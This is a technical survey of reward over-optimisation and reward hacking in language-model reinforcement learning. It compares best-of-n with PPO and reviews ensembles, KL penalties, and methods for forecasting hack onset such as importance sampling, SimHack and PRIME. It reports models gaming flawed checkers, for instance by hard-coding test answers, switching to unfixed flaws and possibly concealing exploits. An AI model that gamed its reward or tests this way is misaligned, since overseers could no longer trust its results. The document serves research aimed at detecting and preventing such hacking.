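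A small average divergence can also hide a serious change. Suppose that, for one prompt in a set of 1,000, a policy used to give a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and now always gives it. If nothing else changes, its divergence from the original policy is 6.9 nats on that prompt but only 0.007 nats averaged over all 1,000.

The tilted policy, the exact solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, has the lowest divergence of any policy with the same average proxy reward. Best-of-n often comes close to this minimum. The additional nats in a PPO run are therefore mostly drift that wasn't needed to reach the same proxy reward. Some of that drift may be harmless, like the quotation marks, and some may be an important side effect of training.

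The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers comparisons between best-of-n and PPO valid in some contexts, and notes that KL divergence can be measured for both. However, equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that KL gave clean trends within each method, but they advise against using it to compare methods.

### What a KL penalty changed

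The PPO runs above had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold reward, so the gap between the two grew. The penalty also made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and report some evidence of this. PPO also discourages updates that move the policy far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference policy. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

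### Reward model ensembles under both methods

Two studies tested whether combining several reward models prevents over-optimisation. Both used best-of-n and PPO, so their results show whether a remedy that works under one method also works under the other.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) copied Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies, usually of 44 million parameters, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Human raters' disagreement rate is often about 25%, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

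The five scores were combined in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four proxies give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. The average is 2, so one faulty proxy can still make a bad response look good. The lowest score is 1. The variance is 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5 the third method gives 0.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. The lowest-score and variance rules prevented over-optimisation completely, with or without label noise. Averaging prevented it only when the labels were clean. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

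With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the fall in gold reward but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which sacrificed almost no gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did reduce the gold reward. Anyone who had tested these ensembles only with best-of-n would have concluded that they needed no KL penalty.

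PPO may have optimised the proxies harder than best-of-n did. Coste and colleagues plot PPO runs up to a KL divergence of 150, but they estimate it for PPO by averaging half the squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. For whole responses, that average is never less than half the square of the true divergence, so an estimate of 150 means a true divergence of at most about 17 nats. That upper limit is still twice the divergence that best-of-n reached.

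Label noise can also make best-of-n performance start to decline at a much smaller n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with the same 25% noise in which performance declined beyond n = 16.

*Helping or Herding?*, from Google, used human preference data for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts, and factual consistency labels for news summaries. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They built some ensembles from reward models with different pretraining seeds and others from models that differed only in their fine-tuning.

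Best-of-n used at most 64 samples. For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 90% of the time with an ensemble of differently pretrained models, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single proxy. Reinforcement learning produced much larger divergences, and the gold reward sometimes fell while the training objective still improved. This happened most often with single proxies and least often with differently pretrained ensembles.

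The remedies ranked in the same order under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but the size of their advantage sometimes differed. In dialogue, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not statistically significant with best-of-32, whereas ensembles of differently pretrained models did particularly well under reinforcement learning. The results for both methods also depended on which model judged the outputs. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the proxies, and it detected less reward hacking after reinforcement learning than PaLM 2, a separate language model.

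When all the reward models in an ensemble shared an error, the language model learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning. About half of the dialogue answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and factual news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of factual errors.

The lists would probably have shown up without training. If the reference policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, 32 samples would include at least one list on 93% of prompts. Counting simple features of the winning samples, such as lists and length, could therefore reveal a proxy's preference for them before any training.

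### Whether a good best-of-n score predicts good training

Developers often have to choose among many proxies, and a test that takes little compute would be useful if it ranked them in the same order as training does. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark in which reward models mostly have to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also measured how 113 reward models performed in best-of-16 on seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark and best-of-16 scores was 0.87.

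They then trained a policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that had written the best-of-16 responses. Before PPO, that model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
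|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the three highest best-of-16 scores but were among the worst for PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a proxy used for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch between these reward models and the policy was small by most standards, since Llama 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy share a base model and differ only in later training. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap in PPO performance.

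Best-of-16 was useful mainly for spotting very bad proxies. Across all 17 reward models, best-of-16 and PPO scores have a correlation of 0.85, but this figure depends almost entirely on the worst of the reward models with flipped labels. Without that model, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Among the nine good reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and data, the rank correlation is zero, though their PPO scores all lay between 59.5 and 60.7, so there may have been little real difference to predict.

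Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across several training settings for each reward model. This measures how good a policy the proxy can produce, but doesn't show any later fall in quality. It also doesn't explain the poor Llama results, because the best checkpoint would be close to where training started whether the policy improved slowly or got worse early.

Reinforcement learning may progress slowly even against a proxy that works well for best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when a proxy gives nearly equal scores to the responses that a policy usually writes. Suppose a proxy scores sensible answers far above nonsense, but scores all the sensible ones within a hundredth of a point of each other. If it ranks them correctly, best-of-n still picks the best one, while reinforcement learning gets only a faint signal. The paper's lower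 bound on training time is proportional to the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. The variance depends on the policy as well as the proxy, so a proxy that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another.

Other studies also suggest caution about choosing proxies by accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with results after training.

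*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its benchmark's ranking of reward models with their rankings when used for best-of-n and PPO. The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. All the reported correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covers only six reward models. With so few, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so their similarity is weak evidence that the two uses are about equally hard to predict.

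### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

The main argument for using best-of-n as a stand-in for reinforcement learning is that gold reward followed a similar path against proxy reward under both methods in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If this holds generally, gold reward depends more on the proxy reward a policy has reached than on the optimisation method. The evidence comes mostly from one family of models, and a long training run can reach proxy rewards that best-of-n cannot match at any practical n. A developer can record the highest proxy reward that best-of-n reached and treat the best-of-n curve as uninformative once training passes it.

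The ensemble studies support a more modest use of best-of-n, which is deciding which remedies to try first in training. Remedies ranked in much the same order under best-of-n as under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n was less reliable for judging whether a remedy was sufficient, as Coste and colleagues' need for a KL penalty shows, so a remedy chosen this way still needs further checks to establish that it is safe to use.

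The Llama-based proxies are the clearest evidence against best-of-n as a predictor. One could fairly reply that these runs show a failure to improve, not necessarily over-optimisation, and that developers can avoid the problem by building the proxy from the policy's own lineage. But this means a best-of-n result applies to a particular pair of proxy and policy, so a high score with one policy is not a reason to expect the proxy to work with another.

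Another objection is that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that best-of-n would never select from the reference policy's samples. Drawing more samples only partly addresses this.

### Effects that need weight updates

Training can make very rare behaviour common. Suppose an exploit starts in one response out of 100,000, and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1. After 60 updates it still appears in only 0.3% of responses, but after about 121 it appears in half. Real growth would be less smooth. With 256 rollouts per update, the exploit would first appear after about 390 updates on average, which is one reason the onset of hacking can vary so much between seeds.

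In principle, best-of-n would find the same exploit with a large enough n, but a rare exploit may take more samples than researchers have the compute to draw. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write programs that draw pictures. The paper estimates that best-of-n sampling from an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match what reinforcement learning achieved within 1,000 steps. This estimate extends straight-line fits far beyond the measured range, and the paper cites earlier work on mathematics in which 100 to 1,000 samples were enough. Both figures concern real improvement, but a similarly rare exploit would be just as hard to find by sampling.

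Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so it cannot show a behaviour spreading from one prompt to another, however large n is. Suppose the reference policy can find a certain exploit on 1% of prompts and almost never on the rest. Best-of-n will return it on at most about 1% of prompts. In training, the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding the exploit where it works can teach the model to try it elsewhere, as happened in Khalifa and colleagues' number game. Training can also teach a model to conceal what it is doing.

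Optimisation pressure also compounds, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reached 5 nats after 1,000 steps would then reach about 20 after 2,000, which is more than best-of-n can reach in practice.

Developers can relieve some of this pressure by retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during the run. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if training covers the distance d in k equal stretches, with a new proxy for each:

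R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single stretch of d = 4 gives a gain of 1.23, whereas four stretches of d = 1 give a total of 4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the number of stretches, k, is large, because each stretch is then too short for the formula to hold.

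## Predicting from cheap measurements whether a full run will hack

A developer who has tested a proxy with best-of-n may still want to know whether a particular training run will end in hacking, and roughly when. This is hardest to forecast when the untrained policy hardly ever shows the hack.

### How often a rare hack turns up

If a hack has probability p per response, n responses include at least one with probability

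1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model hacks in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts before training, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a hack. The runs in Deng and colleagues' programming experiments averaged about 59,000 rollouts. At the same starting rate, a run of that length would include about six hacks that training could reinforce, with only a 0.3% chance of including none.

A best-of-n measurement with 1,000 responses to each of 128 prompts generates more than twice as many responses as the run, and about 13 of them would be hacks. But best-of-n can miss these hacks because it returns only one top-scoring response per prompt. Suppose the proxy is a test suite that the hack passes, and 30% of the model's programs pass honestly. A hack among 1,000 responses then ties with about 300 honest programs, so best-of-n returns a hack for only about 0.03% of such prompts. On a problem that the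 model can't solve, the hack is the only program that passes, so best-of-n returns it whenever it appears. Researchers should therefore search all the responses for hacks, not just the winners.

Researchers should also spread their samples over many prompts. An average hack rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean 1 in 100 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. In that case, a thousand responses to a single randomly chosen prompt would contain no hacks 99% of the time and about ten hacks 1% of the time.

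Competition from honest answers also affects how strongly training reinforces a hack. Many recent runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of 16, GRPO strongly reinforces a hack if the other 15 responses fail, but does not reinforce it if all 16 earn full reward.

### Importance sampling

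When a hack is too rare to sample directly, researchers can try *importance sampling*. They sample from a different distribution q, the proposal, in which hacks are common, and correct for the difference afterwards:

estimated hack rate = average of h(y) × p(y)/q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if response y is a hack and 0 otherwise, and p(y) is its probability under the model of interest. If 20% of the proposal's responses are hacks, and each hack is 2,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the model, the model's estimated hack rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A hundred samples from the proposal would include about 20 hacks.

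The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every hack that the model can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong, because there may be many kinds of hack and the proposal may rarely produce some of them. Suppose the model hacks deliberately once in a million responses and by accident once in 10,000. If the proposal writes mostly deliberate hacks and almost never accidental ones, nearly every estimate will be close to one in a million. The estimate will be much higher only when the sample includes a rare accidental hack, which carries an enormous weight.

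EleutherAI ran into this problem with a method called *reasoning interpolation*. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploitative programs, without any reasoning, and let this copy write reasoning and solutions of its own.
2. Take the opening words of the copy's reasoning and place them at the start of the original model's reasoning.
3. Let the original model finish, check whether it hacks, and weight the result by how likely the opening is under each model.

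Reinforcement learning had rarely produced hacking in EleutherAI's earlier experiments, so EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, a more predictable method, to teach GPT-OSS 20B to exploit flawed checkers. It compared the estimates with ordinary sampling at successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Rate from ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
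| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. Later estimates came within a factor of about five, but only once hacks were common enough to count directly, and some of them exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

The reasoning behind the early hacks helps to explain the failure. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 hacks contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with only 17% of hacks by checkpoint 44. In the early hacks, the model had mostly exploited the checker without planning to, whereas the borrowed openings tended to steer it towards deliberate exploitation.

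The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate. All six cases that exceeded 10% had higher slopes than all ten that didn't. When the openings were written by Claude, an unrelated model, the predictions were hardly better than guessing. But eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other data, so the test mostly separated models that were being taught to hack from models that weren't. It provides little evidence that the method can predict which of two similar reinforcement learning runs will hack.

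Importance sampling has worked much better for estimating the probability of harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built their proposal distribution by adding a vector to the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. They kept this distribution close to the original model's by tuning the strength of the change and mixing in the original model. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and their estimates matched brute-force ones that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

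One likely reason for the difference is that a harmful answer to a harmful question mainly requires the model not to refuse, so a single change to the model makes most such answers more likely. Programs, by contrast, can exploit a checker in many unrelated ways. Angell and colleagues also compared their estimates with only 10,000 ordinary samples per question, too few to confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000.

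Other methods estimate rare behaviour without such a modified copy. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) includes methods that search for inputs likely to trigger a single rare token, whereas a hack is a whole program. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures behaviour on 100 to 1,000 prompts and uses the results to predict behaviour on larger numbers of prompts, including behaviour that never appeared in the test. Both papers' methods apply to a fixed model, and even an exact rate of hacking before training would not be enough to predict how training will change that rate.

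### How much the starting rate reveals

The simplest forecast is that a hack will take over sooner if it is more common at the start. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this by asking Llama 3.2 1B for a story about an ancient forest and giving extra reward whenever the story contained a chosen word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run had 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

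| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but all of them did. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that rarity affects how fast a hack spreads but not whether it can.

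The data are too limited to support this. All six starting rates are whole multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that they come from 640 stories, only one of which contained "Tuesday". The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. If it was close to the measured 0.16%, a run of 12,800 stories would include about 20 with the word even without any learning. A hack with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 12% chance of appearing in a run of that length.

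A second set of experiments showed that onset also depends on the rest of the task. The secret word was "silver", and the visible part of the reward came from checks such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences. When the model had to pass every check to earn any visible reward, that reward stayed near zero, and half of the responses contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest check counted, every response passed from the start, and half contained "silver" by step 47. When the visible reward was the average over all the checks, which left room for steady improvement, "silver" took 58 steps to appear in half of the responses, and 77 steps when there were seven checks.

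Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two parts of the reward compete. When a task is trivial or impossible, all responses get the same visible reward, so the secret word is the only difference left to learn from. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO. It also explains why banning the letter "v" helped the secret word "silver" spread, even though it contains a "v", because the ban made the visible reward harder to improve. The ordering of the settings is suggestive, but small differences in onset between single runs could be due to the random seed.

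The post also found that the hidden reward varied most between responses just as hacking took off. This can't serve as an early warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is always greatest when half of the responses earn it, and the post defines take-off as that same halfway point.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, give a better test of whether rare behaviour always spreads. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games where a key usually opens a chest, but it is better to try another tool after the key has failed twice. By changing the training games, they could make this switch as rare as they liked. Switching is the right move in their game and not a hack, but in both cases reinforcement learning has to find a rare action that earns reward.

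When the switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning cut the small probability that the models had given it by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch. So a rare behaviour that fails to spread in a short run may still spread in a longer one.

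Before training, one can calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one response takes the rare action and wins. This number alone predicted these outcomes well. A run had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch when the number was about 10, an even chance at 35, and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. For the 20 longer runs, the formula predicted 15.1 successes.

The count shows why six hacks in 59,000 rollouts may be too few for hacking to increase during training. In groups of 16, they would fall in about six groups, and if the puzzle's threshold applied, hacking would increase sharply in fewer than one run in ten. The threshold can't be reused for other training setups, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size. The count might still apply to reward hacks, but nobody has tested this.

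Models that start with almost the same hack rate can also end up with very different rates, as they did in Khalifa and colleagues' number game. But models in that game began to hack sooner when 10% or 20% of their 2,000 earlier fine-tuning examples showed cheating than when 5% did.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theoretical reason why the starting rate isn't enough. They consider a checker that accepts all correct responses and some hacks, and ask when hacks will make up a growing share of the accepted responses. Let q be that share, and let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make hacks, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. The share grows exactly when

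(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. But when hacks are rare, q is close to zero and the first term usually decides the outcome. The first term is positive if moving from rejected responses towards correct ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Hacking can therefore increase in one model and decrease in another with the same starting share. The theory assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, to which every possible hack contributes a little. Real runs update only on the responses they sample, which adds the randomness that the puzzle experiments measured.

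### Simulating a run with SimHack

Deng and colleagues studied the question directly on programming tasks, with 325 runs covering 33 training recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order and training settings. They found that a model with a higher starting hack rate could take much longer to reach hacking onset than one with a lower rate. Changing only the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt also considerably changed when onset occurred.

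Counting the wrong behaviour can also mislead. One of the two loopholes rewarded programs that passed only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most of these programs were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually outnumbered the failed attempts.

Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't train the target model at all. It keeps three probabilities for every training prompt, namely that the response is correct, a hack or something else, and works as follows:

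1. Sample responses from the untrained target model to estimate the three probabilities for each prompt.
2. Fit the simulator to a few real runs, called reference runs, to learn how the responses sampled at each step changed the model's behaviour at the next.
3. Pick the prompts that the target recipe would use at its first step, and draw simulated responses at random from their current probabilities.
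4. Compare each simulated response's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and use the result to update the probabilities for all prompts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the run, and record when hacks first make up half of the responses.
6. Simulate the whole run 100 times to get a range of onset steps.

The update in step 4 works on log-odds. For each prompt, SimHack tracks how far training has shifted the log-odds of a hack, and of a correct response, relative to "something else". Leaving out some smoothing, the rule is

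new shift = old shift + η × (A × old shift + b)

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the responses just drawn. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, while b adds new ones. Because a hack on one prompt can alter b for another, the simulation can show hacking spread between prompts, which best-of-n can't. Suppose a prompt starts with 30% correct responses, 0.1% hacks and 69.9% other responses. If training shifts the log-odds of a hack by 6.55 and leaves those of a correct response alone, hacks rise to 41%.

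In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the outcomes of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They ran each of the eight recipes ten times, using five runs as the ground truth and the other five as a competing forecast.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
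| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack's simulations can beat real runs of the recipe they predict, probably because results vary so much between seeds that ten reference runs and 100 simulations give a steadier median than five real runs. Its advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants a safe point to stop.

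Both methods had zero error on the recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never took over and every run counted as reaching onset at the last step. This recipe lowers both average errors, which are 12.9% and 26.9% without it. The rank correlation also comes from only eight recipes.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose between prompt orders. They designed several orders meant to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation and trained models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before it began was slightly higher. This shows that prompt order matters a great deal, but not how much of the delay was due to SimHack, because Deng and colleagues didn't train models on the hand-designed orders that did worse in simulation.

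Hacking began earlier when there were more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues kept the number of prompts per step the same, so larger groups meant more responses overall and a better chance that any given group contained a hack. In the puzzle experiments, larger groups learned the rare action less often, but those experiments held the total number of responses fixed.

SimHack saves compute mainly for someone comparing many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Estimating the starting probabilities also took 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million responses, roughly 17 times the number of rollouts in an average run. Both steps are needed only once for each starting model, and further simulations take almost no compute.

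SimHack's other requirements are harder to meet. The reference runs must come from the same environment, and the target recipe must draw on the same pool of prompts, because SimHack learns a separate set of effects for each prompt. If a hack never appears in the initial samples, SimHack has no real starting rate for it and substitutes a small positive number. Deng and colleagues tested SimHack on two loopholes they already knew about, and the main results concern only one.

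SimHack also needs a detector that can label hacks. Deng and colleagues had complete test suites and reference solutions for this. A developer can't use the training reward instead. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of prompts, responses and the checker's verdicts looks the same whether or not the accepted responses are correct, so some information about correctness has to come from outside that record.

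### Probing the model during training

Another approach is to start the run and look for signs of hacking before it becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measure a model's ability to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the tests will accept it, and explain how to exploit any difference. They call this ability PRIME.

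In their main experiments, they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed complete ones, and asked three questions about each program, one for each part of the ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three grades were at least 4.

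The score reached 0.35 around step 124, and sustained hacking began around step 164. The 40-step lead is useful, but by step 124 the run was already three-quarters of the way to that onset. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the results, though they report the same order of events for nearby values. They define sustained hacking as a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, so their onset steps aren't comparable with SimHack's, which use 50%.

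The better evidence is that the score helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is known. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, those with a low score had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, and those with a high score had a rate of 37%. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time but had a low score had a rate of only 25% after the same interval, so a developer who watched the hack rate alone would have wrongly expected them to hack more than the high-score checkpoints that started below 5%.

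A high score still doesn't mean that a model will hack, because hacking also depends on the reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. The score is best read as a measure of how quickly a model could exploit a flawed reward.

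### What each forecast needs

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting hacks in a pool | Many samples from the starting model and a hack detector | Whether a run is likely to meet the hack | Rewarded words and programming loopholes |
| Importance sampling | A modified copy of the model that produces the behaviour often | The current rate, or which exploits are becoming likelier | Harmful answers and supervised training on exploits |
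| Expected successful groups | The rare action's success rate on each prompt, and a threshold from earlier runs | The chance that a run learns the action | Puzzle games |
| SimHack | Reference runs, the same prompts and a hack detector | The range of likely onset steps | Two programming loopholes, with models up to 4 billion parameters |
| PRIME score | Checkpoints from the run itself, known hacks and judges | The hack rate some 20 or more steps ahead | Three programming loopholes |

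SimHack is the only one of these that predicts an onset step before the target run begins. It suits a developer who trains repeatedly in the same environment and already has reference runs. Someone planning a single run in a new environment would do better to count hacks in a large pool, check that the honest task is neither trivial nor impossible, and then probe early checkpoints. The pool count can show that training could find a hack, but a low count is weak evidence of safety.

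Every method in the table requires the researcher to know what the hack looks like, so a forecast for one exploit can be accurate and still understate the risk of the run. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three flaws in their tests during training, the model switched to exploiting the third, which accounted for 85–91% of its hacks within 60 steps. A reward may have many flaws that nobody has listed. If ten independent exploits each had a 10% chance of taking over, at least one would take over in about 65% of runs.
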